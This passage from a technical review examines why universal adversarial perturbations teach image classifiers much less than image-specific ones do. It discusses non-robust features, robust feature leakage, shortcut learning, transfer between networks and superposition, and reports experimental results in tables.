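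They also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained model uses, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. It classified 85.4% of ordinary images correctly, and 48.2% under perturbations with a Euclidean norm of 0.25. A network trained on the original images scored 95.3% and 4.5%. The training data therefore account for at least some of the vulnerability.

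### The same test with universal perturbations

Park and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment with universal perturbations and ResNet-18 networks. Computing a separate universal perturbation for every image would have taken a lot of compute, so all the images in a batch shared one. They kept only the images on which the perturbation produced its target label, and reduced the image-specific dataset to match. They also kept the new labels independent of the original ones so that the visible objects couldn't help the new network.

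The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Both datasets have ten classes, so chance accuracy is 10%.

| Data and perturbation limit | Trained on image-specific perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-class ImageNet, Euclidean norm 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten-class ImageNet, maximum norm 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

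The new networks learned something about real photographs from universal perturbations, but much less than from image-specific ones. With universal perturbations, accuracy rose above chance by about a fifth to a quarter as much. These are the best results over a range of training settings, so a poorly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain the gap.

An accuracy of 23% is low. Park and colleagues note that a ResNet-18 with random internal weights exceeds 30% when only its last layer is trained. That network presumably learned from correct labels, which makes its task easier, but the comparison still shows how little the model with 23% accuracy learned from the universal perturbations.

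### What happens as more images share a perturbation?

To see where the signal is lost, Park and colleagues varied the number of images that had to share each perturbation. With one image, the perturbation is image-specific.

| Images sharing each perturbation | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 |
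| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 |

Accuracy drops by 17 points when two images share a perturbation, changes little as the number of images rises to eight, and then falls steeply. The small rise at four images may be chance. Park and colleagues used only one set of training settings for the shared perturbations, which probably explains why the last figure is below the 23.2% from the main experiment.

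Most of the predictive signal has therefore gone before the magnified patterns become clearly recognisable, at about 64 images.

One possible explanation is that images sharing a perturbation divide its norm budget, so two images with a total budget of 6 would be like separate images with a budget of 3 each. Park and colleagues tested this by computing image-specific perturbations with a norm of 3. A network trained on them reached 76.6%, compared with 57.1% for pairs of images sharing a norm of 6. Halving the budget did no harm, so a divided budget can't explain the first drop.

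Each image's share of the budget may also be larger than the one used in this test. If the parts of the perturbation that serve two images are perpendicular and equally long, each has a norm of 6/√2, or about 4.2. The test used a smaller budget and still showed no loss. But it covered only pairs, and a perturbation shared by 256 images could leave so little for each that the budget does matter.

Park and colleagues suggest that a shared perturbation has to interact with the different non-robust features already in each image. This fits the earlier finding that image-specific perturbations seem to form features only in combination with their image, which a shared perturbation can't do.

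Restricting each universal perturbation to a more similar set of images restored little of the signal. Accuracy was 23.9% when each perturbation had to work only on images from one broad class, such as dogs, and 27.1% when it had to work only on one original ImageNet class, such as a breed of terrier. Both were far below the 74.5% for image-specific perturbations.

### Could robust features account for the remaining signal?

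The remaining accuracy might come entirely from robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a perturbation can also shift a robust feature slightly, and a new network might learn from that shift.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A perturbation can change it by only 0.1, so it is robust. After random relabelling, half of the images labelled "cat" show dogs, so the feature no longer predicts the label. But if every perturbation moves the feature 0.1 towards the new label, its average becomes +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A network could learn the right rule from this small difference and apply it to ordinary images, where the difference is much larger.

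This can't help when the labels are shifted. The images labelled "cat" all show dogs, so the perturbation only raises the feature from −1 to −0.9. A network that learns from this feature will label dogs "cat".

Goh measured the leakage in the datasets of Ilyas and colleagues with only ten linear features, taken from a robust linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, a classifier using these features reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random-label dataset and 6.8% when trained on the shifted-label one. Goh therefore considers the shifted-label result much better evidence for non-robust features. The 23.5% is a lower bound on the leakage, since more complex robust features might recover more.

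That figure is almost identical to the 23.3% that Park and colleagues obtained from universal perturbations on CIFAR-10. Leakage can therefore be large enough to produce a result of that size, but the perturbations and their norms differ, so the match doesn't show that the universal result comes from leakage.

Park and colleagues ran three checks. The first used shifted labels on the ten-class ImageNet subset, with a maximum norm of 8/255. The new network reached up to 19.1% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 26.5% for random labels. Since leakage should push accuracy below 10% here, some of the signal must come from another source. About 55% of the gain over chance remained after the switch from random to shifted labels, compared with 63% in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. The universal signal is therefore much weaker, but it doesn't seem to depend much more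 on leakage.

As another check, they froze the last-layer features of networks trained on correctly labelled photographs and trained only a linear classifier on the universal dataset.

| Source of the frozen features | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network used to compute the perturbations | 36.9% |
| Same architecture, different random start | 35.0% |
| Ordinary VGG16 | 26.4% |
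| Adversarially trained model | 22.3% |

Park and colleagues conclude that leakage happens but can't explain the whole signal, because the adversarially trained model's features did worst. But the gap to VGG16 is only about four points, and at 22.3%, the adversarially trained model's features still achieve three quarters of the gain over chance of a network trained from scratch.

This probably overstates the leakage. The adversarially trained model classified 87.6% of ordinary test images correctly but only 59.2% of perturbed ones, so many of its features are not fully robust, and the linear classifier could have used these.

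In the remaining check, Park and colleagues computed a "bird" perturbation with a norm of 6 on an ordinary network and multiplied it by increasing amounts. If the perturbation worked by slightly changing robust features, an adversarially trained model should respond to a strong enough version. Both the original network and a second ordinary network responded more as the perturbation grew, but the adversarially trained model did not respond at any scale. A universal perturbation computed on the adversarially trained model, with a norm of 30, did fool it. That perturbation also fooled the ordinary network, even after they scaled it down.

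Park and colleagues repeated the rescaling with separate patches of the "bird" perturbation. None of the patches affected the adversarially trained model, not even those that looked most like a bird. They infer that non-robust features can be intelligible, and that networks may be fragile partly because they rely on faint cues that people can also recognise.

The adversarially trained model could respond to the perturbations too weakly to change its label but strongly enough for a new classifier to learn from its features. This would explain why the rescaling result seems to conflict with the 22.3% from the frozen features. In the rescaling test, a perturbation succeeds only if it changes the predicted label to "bird", whereas a linear classifier can learn from small shifts in the features that are consistent across thousands of images. The rescaling test also covered only one target class.

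### A shortcut that hides the useful signal

Low accuracy after training might also mean that universal perturbations are too easy to learn from. In the image-specific dataset, every image has its own perturbation, so the new network has to find what all the "bird" perturbations have in common. In the universal dataset, many images share the same pattern. The network could learn to detect that pattern, fit its training data perfectly and never learn the predictive features that the pattern also contains. It would then fail on ordinary photographs, which don't contain the pattern.

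Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition, but finds two common elements: a shortcut is easy to learn, and a network that learns only the shortcut doesn't learn to solve the task in general.

Experiments on protecting personal photographs show how strong this effect can be. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) added faint noise to CIFAR-10 training images to stop networks from learning anything useful from them. The labels remained correct, so the visible objects were still the best guide to them. Networks learned normally when each image had its own random noise, but when all images of a class had the same random noise, the networks learned to recognise the noise and did badly on ordinary images.

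They also tested universal adversarial perturbations, computed with the procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, using one fixed pattern for each class. The new network's accuracy on ordinary images never exceeded 50% and fell later in training. Image-specific adversarial noise had no such effect.

The most effective noise was computed to make the training images as easy to classify as possible. Adding one such pattern per class to the training images reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary images from 95.0% to 16.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 76.5% to 2.7% on a 100-class part of ImageNet.

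These results make the shortcut explanation plausible. If a repeated pattern can stop a network from learning about clearly visible objects, it could also stop one from learning faint non-robust features. The universal dataset offers even fewer useful alternatives to the pattern, because its random labels make the visible objects useless for predicting the label. The result for random noise also shows that a pattern can have this effect just by being repeated, since the noise has no particular connection to any class.

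*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, 2021) explains why networks learn this kind of noise so easily. A linear classifier can separate the perturbations by label almost perfectly, and simple artificial perturbations with the same property were just as damaging as optimised ones.

However, easy separation can't be the whole explanation. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that a linear classifier could also perfectly separate a set of targeted image-specific perturbations. Yet networks trained on that kind of perturbation learn many useful features, as the 74.5% shows. They also found perturbations that prevented networks from generalising even though a linear classifier separated them less well than it separated the original images.

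Their main experiment tests whether a network that learns a shortcut also learns anything else. They saved copies of a ResNet-18 as it trained on protected CIFAR-10 images, then retrained only the last layer of each copy on 5,000 ordinary images. The table gives the best copy's accuracy for some of the datasets.

| Noise in the original training data | Accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
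| No training, random internal weights | 36.0% |
| Same error-minimising pattern for each class | 34.1% |
| Same blocks of colour for each class | 48.1% |
| Same random noise for each class | 66.8% |
| Targeted image-specific perturbations | 70.0% |

When each class had a fixed random pattern, the network learned many useful features despite its poor test accuracy. It learned them in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and further training damaged them. The fixed error-minimising pattern was the only one that left the network with features no better than random ones.

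So a shortcut can hide useful features without preventing the network from learning them. The same could be true of the networks that Park and colleagues trained for 400 epochs. But the protected images had correct labels, so those networks could have learned the useful features from the visible objects, whereas in the universal dataset only the perturbations could have supplied them.

The frozen-feature experiment by Park and colleagues offers some support for this. A linear classifier trained on the universal dataset using an ordinary network's frozen features reached 36.9%, compared with only 26.5% for a network trained from scratch. The frozen features were learned from correctly labelled photographs, which gave the classifier a considerable advantage. Still, the dataset evidently contains more usable signal than a network learns to use when its features aren't fixed in advance.

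### How much can a shortcut explain?

Park and colleagues also considered whether reusing perturbations might reduce the variety of features in the dataset. Using more distinct universal perturbations raised accuracy only slightly, as did methods intended to make them look more varied. If the network were memorising a few patterns, adding more perturbations should have made that harder and pushed it towards more general features.

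This control is weaker than it seems, because universal perturbations for the same target look similar even with a penalty that encourages variety. Using more of them might still allow the same shortcut.

The experiment with shared images is better evidence against simple memorisation. A typical ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so a dataset built from 60 classes has up to 78,000. If 16 images share each perturbation, there are still several thousand different patterns, or several hundred for each label. A network could hardly treat these as a few fixed patterns, yet accuracy had already fallen to 34.3%. Any shortcut at that stage must be something that the patterns for one label have in common.

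If that common element also occurred in real photographs of the target class, learning it would raise test accuracy. The low accuracy therefore means that what the new network learned most easily from the shared patterns predicts the class of real photographs poorly. The patterns may still contain a more predictive part that the network did not need to learn.

*Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) describes a test of how far a network relies on such a shortcut. The test adds the training patterns to test images, using the pattern for the true label in some cases and for a wrong label in others. If the network has learned only the shortcut, accuracy should be 100% with matching patterns and 0% with wrong ones. For the networks trained on universal perturbations, the test would be most informative if it used newly computed patterns and were combined with retraining the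 last layer on a few thousand correctly labelled photographs. If accuracy after retraining were well above that of random features, it would mean that the network had learned useful features that its original last layer did not use.

### Do other networks respond to the same perturbation?

Transfer between networks gives another kind of evidence. If two networks learn the same non-robust feature from their data, a perturbation that exploits this feature in one network should also work on the other. Testing this doesn't require training a new network on perturbed images, so a shortcut in such training can't explain the result.

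Ilyas and colleagues connected the two kinds of evidence. They trained five architectures on the shifted-label dataset computed with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned best from it were also the ones that ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that don't transfer, and these also failed to teach a new network. (The next section takes up what follows from that.)

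Park and colleagues compared how well universal and image-specific perturbations transfer from one ResNet-18 to a VGG16 and to another ResNet-18 with a different random initialization. They counted only images that the first network misclassified after the perturbation, so that universal perturbations would not be penalized for failing on the first network. Image-specific perturbations still produced the target label on the second network more often for every target class. This agrees with the training results and suggests that universal perturbations rely less on features that networks share.

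The comparison may also favour image-specific perturbations in another way. Both kinds had a norm of 6, but the image-specific ones succeeded on every image, while the universal ones failed on some. An image-specific perturbation can therefore push the target's logit far above the others on the first network, and still succeed on the second network after losing much of that lead. Comparing perturbations that give the first network equal confidence in the target would remove this advantage.

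Zhang and colleagues measured fooling and targeting separately in their 2020 paper. They used COCO photographs to compute a "sea lion" perturbation on each of five ImageNet networks, then tested each perturbation on all five. Each cell gives the fooling rate followed by the targeted success rate.

| Computed on | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.5% / 49.6% | 54.8% / 0.01% | 60.4% / 0.13% | 58.7% / 0.09% | 47.0% / 0.02% |
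| GoogLeNet | 53.3% / 0.02% | 75.5% / 62.1% | 50.5% / 0.17% | 48.8% / 0.14% | 34.9% / 0.34% |
| VGG16 | 53.7% / 0.03% | 41.3% / 0.02% | 93.6% / 82.9% | 83.0% / 13.7% | 36.7% / 0.01% |
| VGG19 | 53.7% / 0.02% | 39.8% / 0.02% | 83.4% / 44.5% | 92.5% / 75.6% | 35.4% / 0.01% |
| ResNet152 | 54.5% / 0.03% | 42.4% / 0.07% | 55.1% / 1.63% | 55.1% / 1.05% | 80.5% / 70.2% |

The perturbations fool other networks fairly well, but mostly don't make them predict the target label. AlexNet's perturbation changed 60.4% of VGG16's labels, but VGG16 labelled only 0.13% of the images "sea lion", about what chance would give with 1,000 classes. The clear exception is the pair of VGG networks, which have very similar designs. Their logits for the perturbations also had correlations of about 0.5, compared with less than 0.3 for most other pairs.

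If the pattern contained a feature that predicts sea lions in photographs, other networks trained on the same photographs should often have learned it and predicted "sea lion", but most did not. The fooling alone is weak evidence of shared features, because Gabor patterns not optimised for any network changed about as many labels within a slightly larger budget. Both kinds of pattern may just disturb frequencies that convolutional networks are generally sensitive to.

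The targeted success rate could still miss a weak shared feature, because a perturbation might raise the "sea lion" logit on another network without making it the highest of 1,000. ResNet152's perturbation may be an example, since it produced "sea lion" on VGG16 about 16 times as often as chance. Measuring the change in the target's logit, or in its rank among the classes, would be more sensitive.

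In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) seem to have found, contrary to Park and colleagues, that more universal perturbations transferred better. They computed targeted perturbations for single images on a DenseNet121, then counted how many other images each perturbation moved to its target class. A method that randomly resizes and pads the image during the search produced more universal perturbations than a basic method, and earlier work had shown that its perturbations also transfer better between networks. They then required each perturbation to work on random crops of its image as well as on the whole image, and reported a 12% improvement in targeted transfer over earlier methods.

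These results conflict less than they seem to, because Wei and colleagues compared image-specific perturbations with one another, and even the more universal ones only had to work on altered versions of a single image. That requirement may remove details that matter only to one network while keeping features that depend on the image's content. A perturbation that has to work on hundreds of different photographs loses those features too. The methods that made the perturbations more universal could also have improved transfer for some other reason, so the correlation doesn't show that universality was responsible. Measuring transfer for the perturbations that Park and colleagues computed from 1, 2, 4 and more images would show whether transfer improves when a few images share a perturbation and then declines as more do.

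## How do disputes over non-robust features bear on universal perturbations?

The training experiments show that some perturbations contain features that predict true labels, but a perturbation could also fool a network without containing any. Such a perturbation is a bug, meaning it exploits a flaw in one trained network rather than a pattern in the data. Much of the dispute since 2019 has been about how common bugs are. Nearly all the experiments use image-specific perturbations, so most of what follows about universal ones is inference.

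### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran built bugs on purpose. The method uses the network under attack, f, and ten other ResNet-18 networks, f₁ to f₁₀, which differ from f only in their random starting weights. For a CIFAR-10 picture with true label y and target label t, it searches for a small change to the picture x that minimises

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where L is the loss. The first term pushes f towards the target, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the true label. A pattern that predicts the target in real photographs would probably move those ten networks too, so the search avoids it.

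The table compares these bugs with ordinary image-specific perturbations. The last two columns describe a new network trained on the perturbed images with shifted labels.

| Perturbation | Target label on f | Target label on a fresh network | New network: true label | New network: next class's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum norm 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Bug, maximum norm 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
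| Ordinary, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Bug, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The bugs fooled f almost every time but almost never fooled a network outside the original eleven. A network trained on them learned to match the visible objects to their shifted labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that the result strengthens the link between transfer and learning, because the network did not learn from perturbations that did not transfer.

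Nakkiran didn't test universal perturbations. Park and colleagues' universal perturbations can't have been pure bugs, because a network trained on them with shifted labels still classified ordinary images better than chance.

The "sea lion" perturbations from the previous section look more like bugs, since they changed many labels on most other networks but hardly ever to "sea lion". Nobody seems to have added Nakkiran's second term to a search for universal perturbations. If such a search found a pattern that made one VGG16 label most photographs "brain coral" while other VGG16 networks kept the true labels, then a dominant label would not have to come from a feature of the data.

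Nakkiran also constructed a dataset in which only bugs can explain adversarial examples. Every picture is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training pictures, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then changed its prediction on almost every test picture. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels caused the weakness. A search for a universal perturbation on this network would be useful because the data contain no fragile pattern for it to exploit.

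### A score for bugs

Bugs that someone builds on purpose say little about how often an ordinary attack produces them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured this with a score that also relies on other copies of the network. They trained four copies from different random starts and averaged their output probabilities. The score for a picture x and its perturbed version x′ is

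score = JS(copies on x, copies on x′) / typical JS for two real pictures with the same two labels

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose a perturbation makes the attacked network classify a dog as a cat. If it moves the copies' output by 0.04, and their outputs for real dogs and real cats typically differ by 0.8, the score is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05. A perturbation with a score near 0 counts as a bug because it barely changes the copies' output. A score near 1 means the perturbation changes their output about as much as replacing the dog with a cat would.

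The table shows the share of successful perturbations that scored below 0.10 on CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 networks. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss.

| Largest pixel change | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
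| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

On the ordinary network, bugs are common among the smallest successful perturbations and nearly absent at 8/255. Bugs apparently require a smaller perturbation budget than useful features do, and a gradient search with a large enough budget tends to find the features. The shares for the adversarially trained model are high, but at the smaller budgets they are based on few successful perturbations, since that model still classified 78.8% of pictures correctly at 5/255.

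Bugs are also fragile when the picture is altered. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured perturbed pictures, as they had in training. Ordinary perturbations still produced the target label 95.1% of the time. Perturbations made with Nakkiran's method did so only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of the pictures carrying them went back to their true label.

Crawford and colleagues attacked pictures one at a time, so universal perturbations have no measured score, but two things suggest it would be high. The usual universal budget of 10/255 is above the level at which bugs had almost disappeared, although the threshold could be different on ImageNet. Universal perturbations also work on many different photographs and keep some of their effect when shifted, so random cropping should not undo them as easily as it undoes bugs.

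But a high score would mean less for a universal perturbation than it does for an image-specific one. The score measures how far the copies' output moves, not which label it moves towards. A checkerboard would probably score high too, because it disrupts many networks, though it has no particular connection to any class. The copies also share an architecture and a training method, so a high score doesn't show that the effect comes from the data alone. For a "sea lion" perturbation, measuring how much the copies' probability for "sea lion" rises would be more informative.

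### Useful for what?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features predict labels and question whether that makes them useful. They computed pictures that produce the same internal response in an ordinary classifier as real photographs do, which should preserve mainly the non-robust features. A second set, computed on an adversarially trained model, should preserve the robust ones. They then trained new networks on each set with four objectives:

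- supervised classification, which uses the labels;
- contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same picture similar representations;
- masked-image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of a picture;
- diffusion, which removes added noise.

For each objective, they trained a linear classifier on the network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached after training on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four objectives was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The non-robust features worked well for supervised classification but much worse for the other objectives. Image-specific perturbations likewise transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between objectives, even when both networks were ResNet-50s.

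Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is narrower than their title suggests. Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful feature by its correlation with the label, and a pattern can have that correlation even if training without labels doesn't favour learning it. The non-robust pictures also came from a supervised network, so they favour the features that such networks use. Against this second objection, Li and colleagues report that non-robust features taken from the other three kinds of network didn't transfer either.

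They did not test universal perturbations. Huang and colleagues showed in *X-Transfer Attacks* that universal perturbations exist for CLIP models, which learn from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. Supervised classifiers are therefore not the only networks that a single pattern can fool, but this doesn't show that the same pattern would fool networks trained in different ways. If the effect comes from recognisable fragments such as bird heads, or from a sensitivity to certain frequencies that convolution creates, a pattern computed on a supervised network should still disturb a contrastive one with the same architecture. The pattern should mostly fail to disturb the contrastive network if the effect comes from the shortcuts that Li and colleagues describe.

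Li and colleagues also found that a network trained in the ordinary way on the supposedly robust pictures was not very robust against stronger attacks. Crawford and colleagues reproduced this. With perturbations of up to 8/255, such a network classified 2.0% of perturbed pictures correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Fewer than one in ten of the successful perturbations scored as bugs, so the new network had apparently learned non-robust features from data meant to exclude them. Cleaning the training data this way is therefore unlikely to remove whatever makes universal perturbations work, though neither group tested this.

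Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of small medical images. A network trained only on mislabelled, perturbed pictures reached a balanced accuracy (which gives every class equal weight) of 59.2% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where chance is 50%. With random labels, some of the accuracy on tissue slides could come from robust feature leakage, so the results don't isolate non-robust features as cleanly as Mouton and colleagues suggest.

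They also compared ordinary and adversarially trained models on clean pictures and on pictures with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar faults.

| Data | Ordinary model, clean | Robust model, clean | Ordinary model, altered | Robust model, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Here the ordinary models gain 10 to 12 points on clean images and lose 21 to 33 points on altered ones. All the perturbations were image-specific. Hirano and colleagues had found strong universal perturbations for networks that classify chest X-rays and retinal scans, so useful non-robust features and universal perturbations both occur in these kinds of image. No one has tested whether the universal perturbations exploit those features. Training a new network on universally perturbed scans with shifted labels would test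 this directly.

### Why one shared pattern could teach a network

It is odd that a network can learn to recognise cats from pictures of dogs labelled "cat". Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that this can happen in a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer and two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and its training pictures x₁ to x_N are nearly perpendicular to one another. An earlier theorem says that such a network, after very long training, divides the classes with a flat boundary. The most effective perturbation towards class +1 is then

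v = ε · Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ / ‖Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ‖

where the λₖ are positive weights. In words, it is a faint mixture of all the training pictures, with class +1 added and class −1 subtracted. The perturbation towards class −1 is the same pattern with the opposite sign.

The formula does not include the picture under attack, so v is in effect a universal perturbation. It is also a feature, in that it predicts true labels, because it combines the training pictures according to their labels. For example, with one cat picture (1, 0), one dog picture (0, 1) and equal weights, the perturbation towards "cat" is a small multiple of (1, −1) for every picture attacked.

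Kumano and colleagues then trained a second network on the perturbed pictures. Its boundary depends on the sum of a term from the mislabelled pictures and a term from the perturbations. The perturbation term always agrees with the original network. When the labels are random, the contributions of the pictures largely cancel. For a test picture that slightly resembles many training pictures, the picture term is at most of order d/N and the perturbation term is of order d/√N, where d is the number of pixel values and N is the number of training pictures. The perturbation term is therefore larger by a factor of about √N, or 100 for 10,000 pictures, ignoring constants. The exceptions are test pictures that closely resemble a few training pictures and hardly resemble the rest.

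This model does not fully explain universal perturbations. It treats image-specific and universal perturbations as identical, so a new network should learn equally well from either. On real images, Park and colleagues found that networks learn far more from image-specific ones. The gap must depend on something the model leaves out, most likely that a deep network's decision boundary is oriented differently near different images.

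The proof also requires very faint perturbations. Adding a shared pattern to the pictures makes them less perpendicular to one another, so ε can grow no faster than √(d/N). Perturbation budgets used in practice don't shrink as the training set grows. The condition therefore excludes cases where the repeated pattern is strong compared with the pictures, which is when a shortcut is most likely.

The same paper reports experiments with image-specific attacks. On CIFAR-10, a new network trained on perturbations limited by Euclidean norm correctly classified 77.1% of ordinary images when the training labels were random and 42.8% when they were shifted. With perturbations that altered only a few pixels, the figures were 54.9% and 16.8%. When the researchers added perturbations to random noise instead of photographs, accuracy was about 30% on handwritten digits but stayed at chance on CIFAR-10.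 *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the assumption of perpendicular data and proves a similar result for very wide networks.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rival explanation that does not require the perturbation to contain a predictive pattern. It proposes that natural images lie on a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, and that the decision boundary runs close to this sheet. Shallow dimples in the boundary place it a distance ε below every cat image and ε above every guacamole image. An attack moves a cat image down by 2ε, which takes it across the boundary.

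A new network then learns from the moved pictures. The cats, at −2ε, are labelled "guacamole", and the guacamoles, at +2ε, are labelled "cat". If the new boundary also keeps a distance of ε from the pictures it learns from, it passes at −ε above the moved cats and at +ε below the moved guacamoles. The old boundary passed through the same places, so the new network classifies unmoved pictures correctly.

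The paper's argument is about image-specific attacks. But if "down" were roughly the same direction all over the sheet, moving every picture down by 2ε would make the network call them all guacamole. A direction in which photographs hardly vary would then produce a dominant label. This fits the finding by Fawzi and colleagues that real images differ unusually little in the directions to which LeNet is most sensitive. However, the sheet would have to be fairly flat. The drawing also has only two classes, so it can't explain why one label out of 1,000 dominates.

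### Fragile cues in ordinary photographs

If a universal perturbation exploits a pattern that occurs in real photographs, that pattern might sometimes fool a network without anyone adding it. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for photographs in which non-robust cues point to the wrong class by taking the ImageNet pictures that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong and an adversarially trained one got right. They found 2,140 among 50,000 pictures (4.3%), compared with 5,002 that the ordinary network got right and the adversarially trained one got wrong.

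When the researchers removed the finest detail, everything above 50 cycles, from the 2,140 pictures, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. They then transplanted the misleading detail to other photographs that both networks recognised, to test whether it works like a universal perturbation. The ordinary network gave the new picture the same wrong label as the original in only 0.17% of cases, barely above the 0.1% expected by chance. When they separated a picture's fine detail and recombined it with the same picture, the network gave the wrong label again 99.9% of the time.

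So this naturally misleading detail depends on the picture it belongs to, much as image-specific perturbations do. Universal perturbations are therefore unlikely to be copies of cues that mislead networks in everyday photographs. There may still be a weaker connection, because a search over thousands of photographs could combine or strengthen faint cues that have no effect when transplanted one at a time.

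The recovery of 31.8% is harder to interpret. The researchers chose pictures that the ordinary network had got wrong, so any small alteration could only raise its accuracy from zero. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 pictures out of the group and 873 new ones into it, which suggests that many were borderline cases. *Natural Jammers* treats this turnover as a property of the network and the data together. Comparing the results with a second ordinary network would show how much of the group reflects non-robust cues and how much reflects the usual disagreement between any two models.

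### Could interference produce a dominant label?

A perturbation could also raise the score for "brain coral" by activating features of other things. This possibility comes from work on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied it in small artificial networks. Each feature has a direction in the network's internal space, but there isn't room for all the directions to be perpendicular, so some overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates any that overlap with it, which is called interference.

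Suppose a network has two internal dimensions and three features: stripes at (1, 0), dots at (0, 1) and coral at (0.7, 0.7). It reads each feature by taking the dot product of the internal state and that feature's direction. A picture with stripes and dots, each at strength 1, gives the state (1, 1). The reading is 1 for stripes, 1 for dots and 1.4 for coral, although the picture contains no coral.

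*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) builds on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), which it describes as finding that adversarial examples exploit overlapping features and that adversarial training reduces superposition. To find out why, Elimadi tested a network that compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. Thirty strong features, scaled by 6.0, stood in for robust features, and seventy weak ones, scaled by 0.2, stood in for non-robust features. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the seventy weak features at all four settings tested, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of them.

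The exact match is less striking than it sounds, because no network could have reconstructed the weak features reliably under this attack. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average input's norm, which comes mostly from the strong features. That makes the budget roughly 0.9 or more, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The network also has no labels, so "non-robust" here only means faint, which Elimadi acknowledges is an approximation.

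The experiment's dimensions allow a rough estimate, although it did not involve dominant labels or universal perturbations. Suppose one of the 100 features is coral, and the features' directions all have length 1 and are spread evenly through the 20 dimensions. A change of size 1 to the coral feature alone raises the coral reading by 1. A change of the same size, spread over all the features in proportion to their overlap with coral, raises it by √(100/20), or about 2.2, and four fifths of that increase comes from features other than coral. The reading is a plain sum, so the increase is the same whatever else the picture contains, and the change acts as a universal perturbation towards coral.

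In principle, interference could produce a dominant label with little or no matching pattern in photographs of that class. It would also explain why some labels dominate, since a class whose direction overlaps with many others would be easier to reach. Real networks have nonlinear steps that suppress some interference, so the effect would be smaller than in this estimate. A new network trained on such perturbations would learn to associate bits of other classes with the wrong label, which fits the poor results of training on universal perturbations. This account does not yet explain why networks learn so much more from image-specific perturbations, which could exploit the same overlaps.

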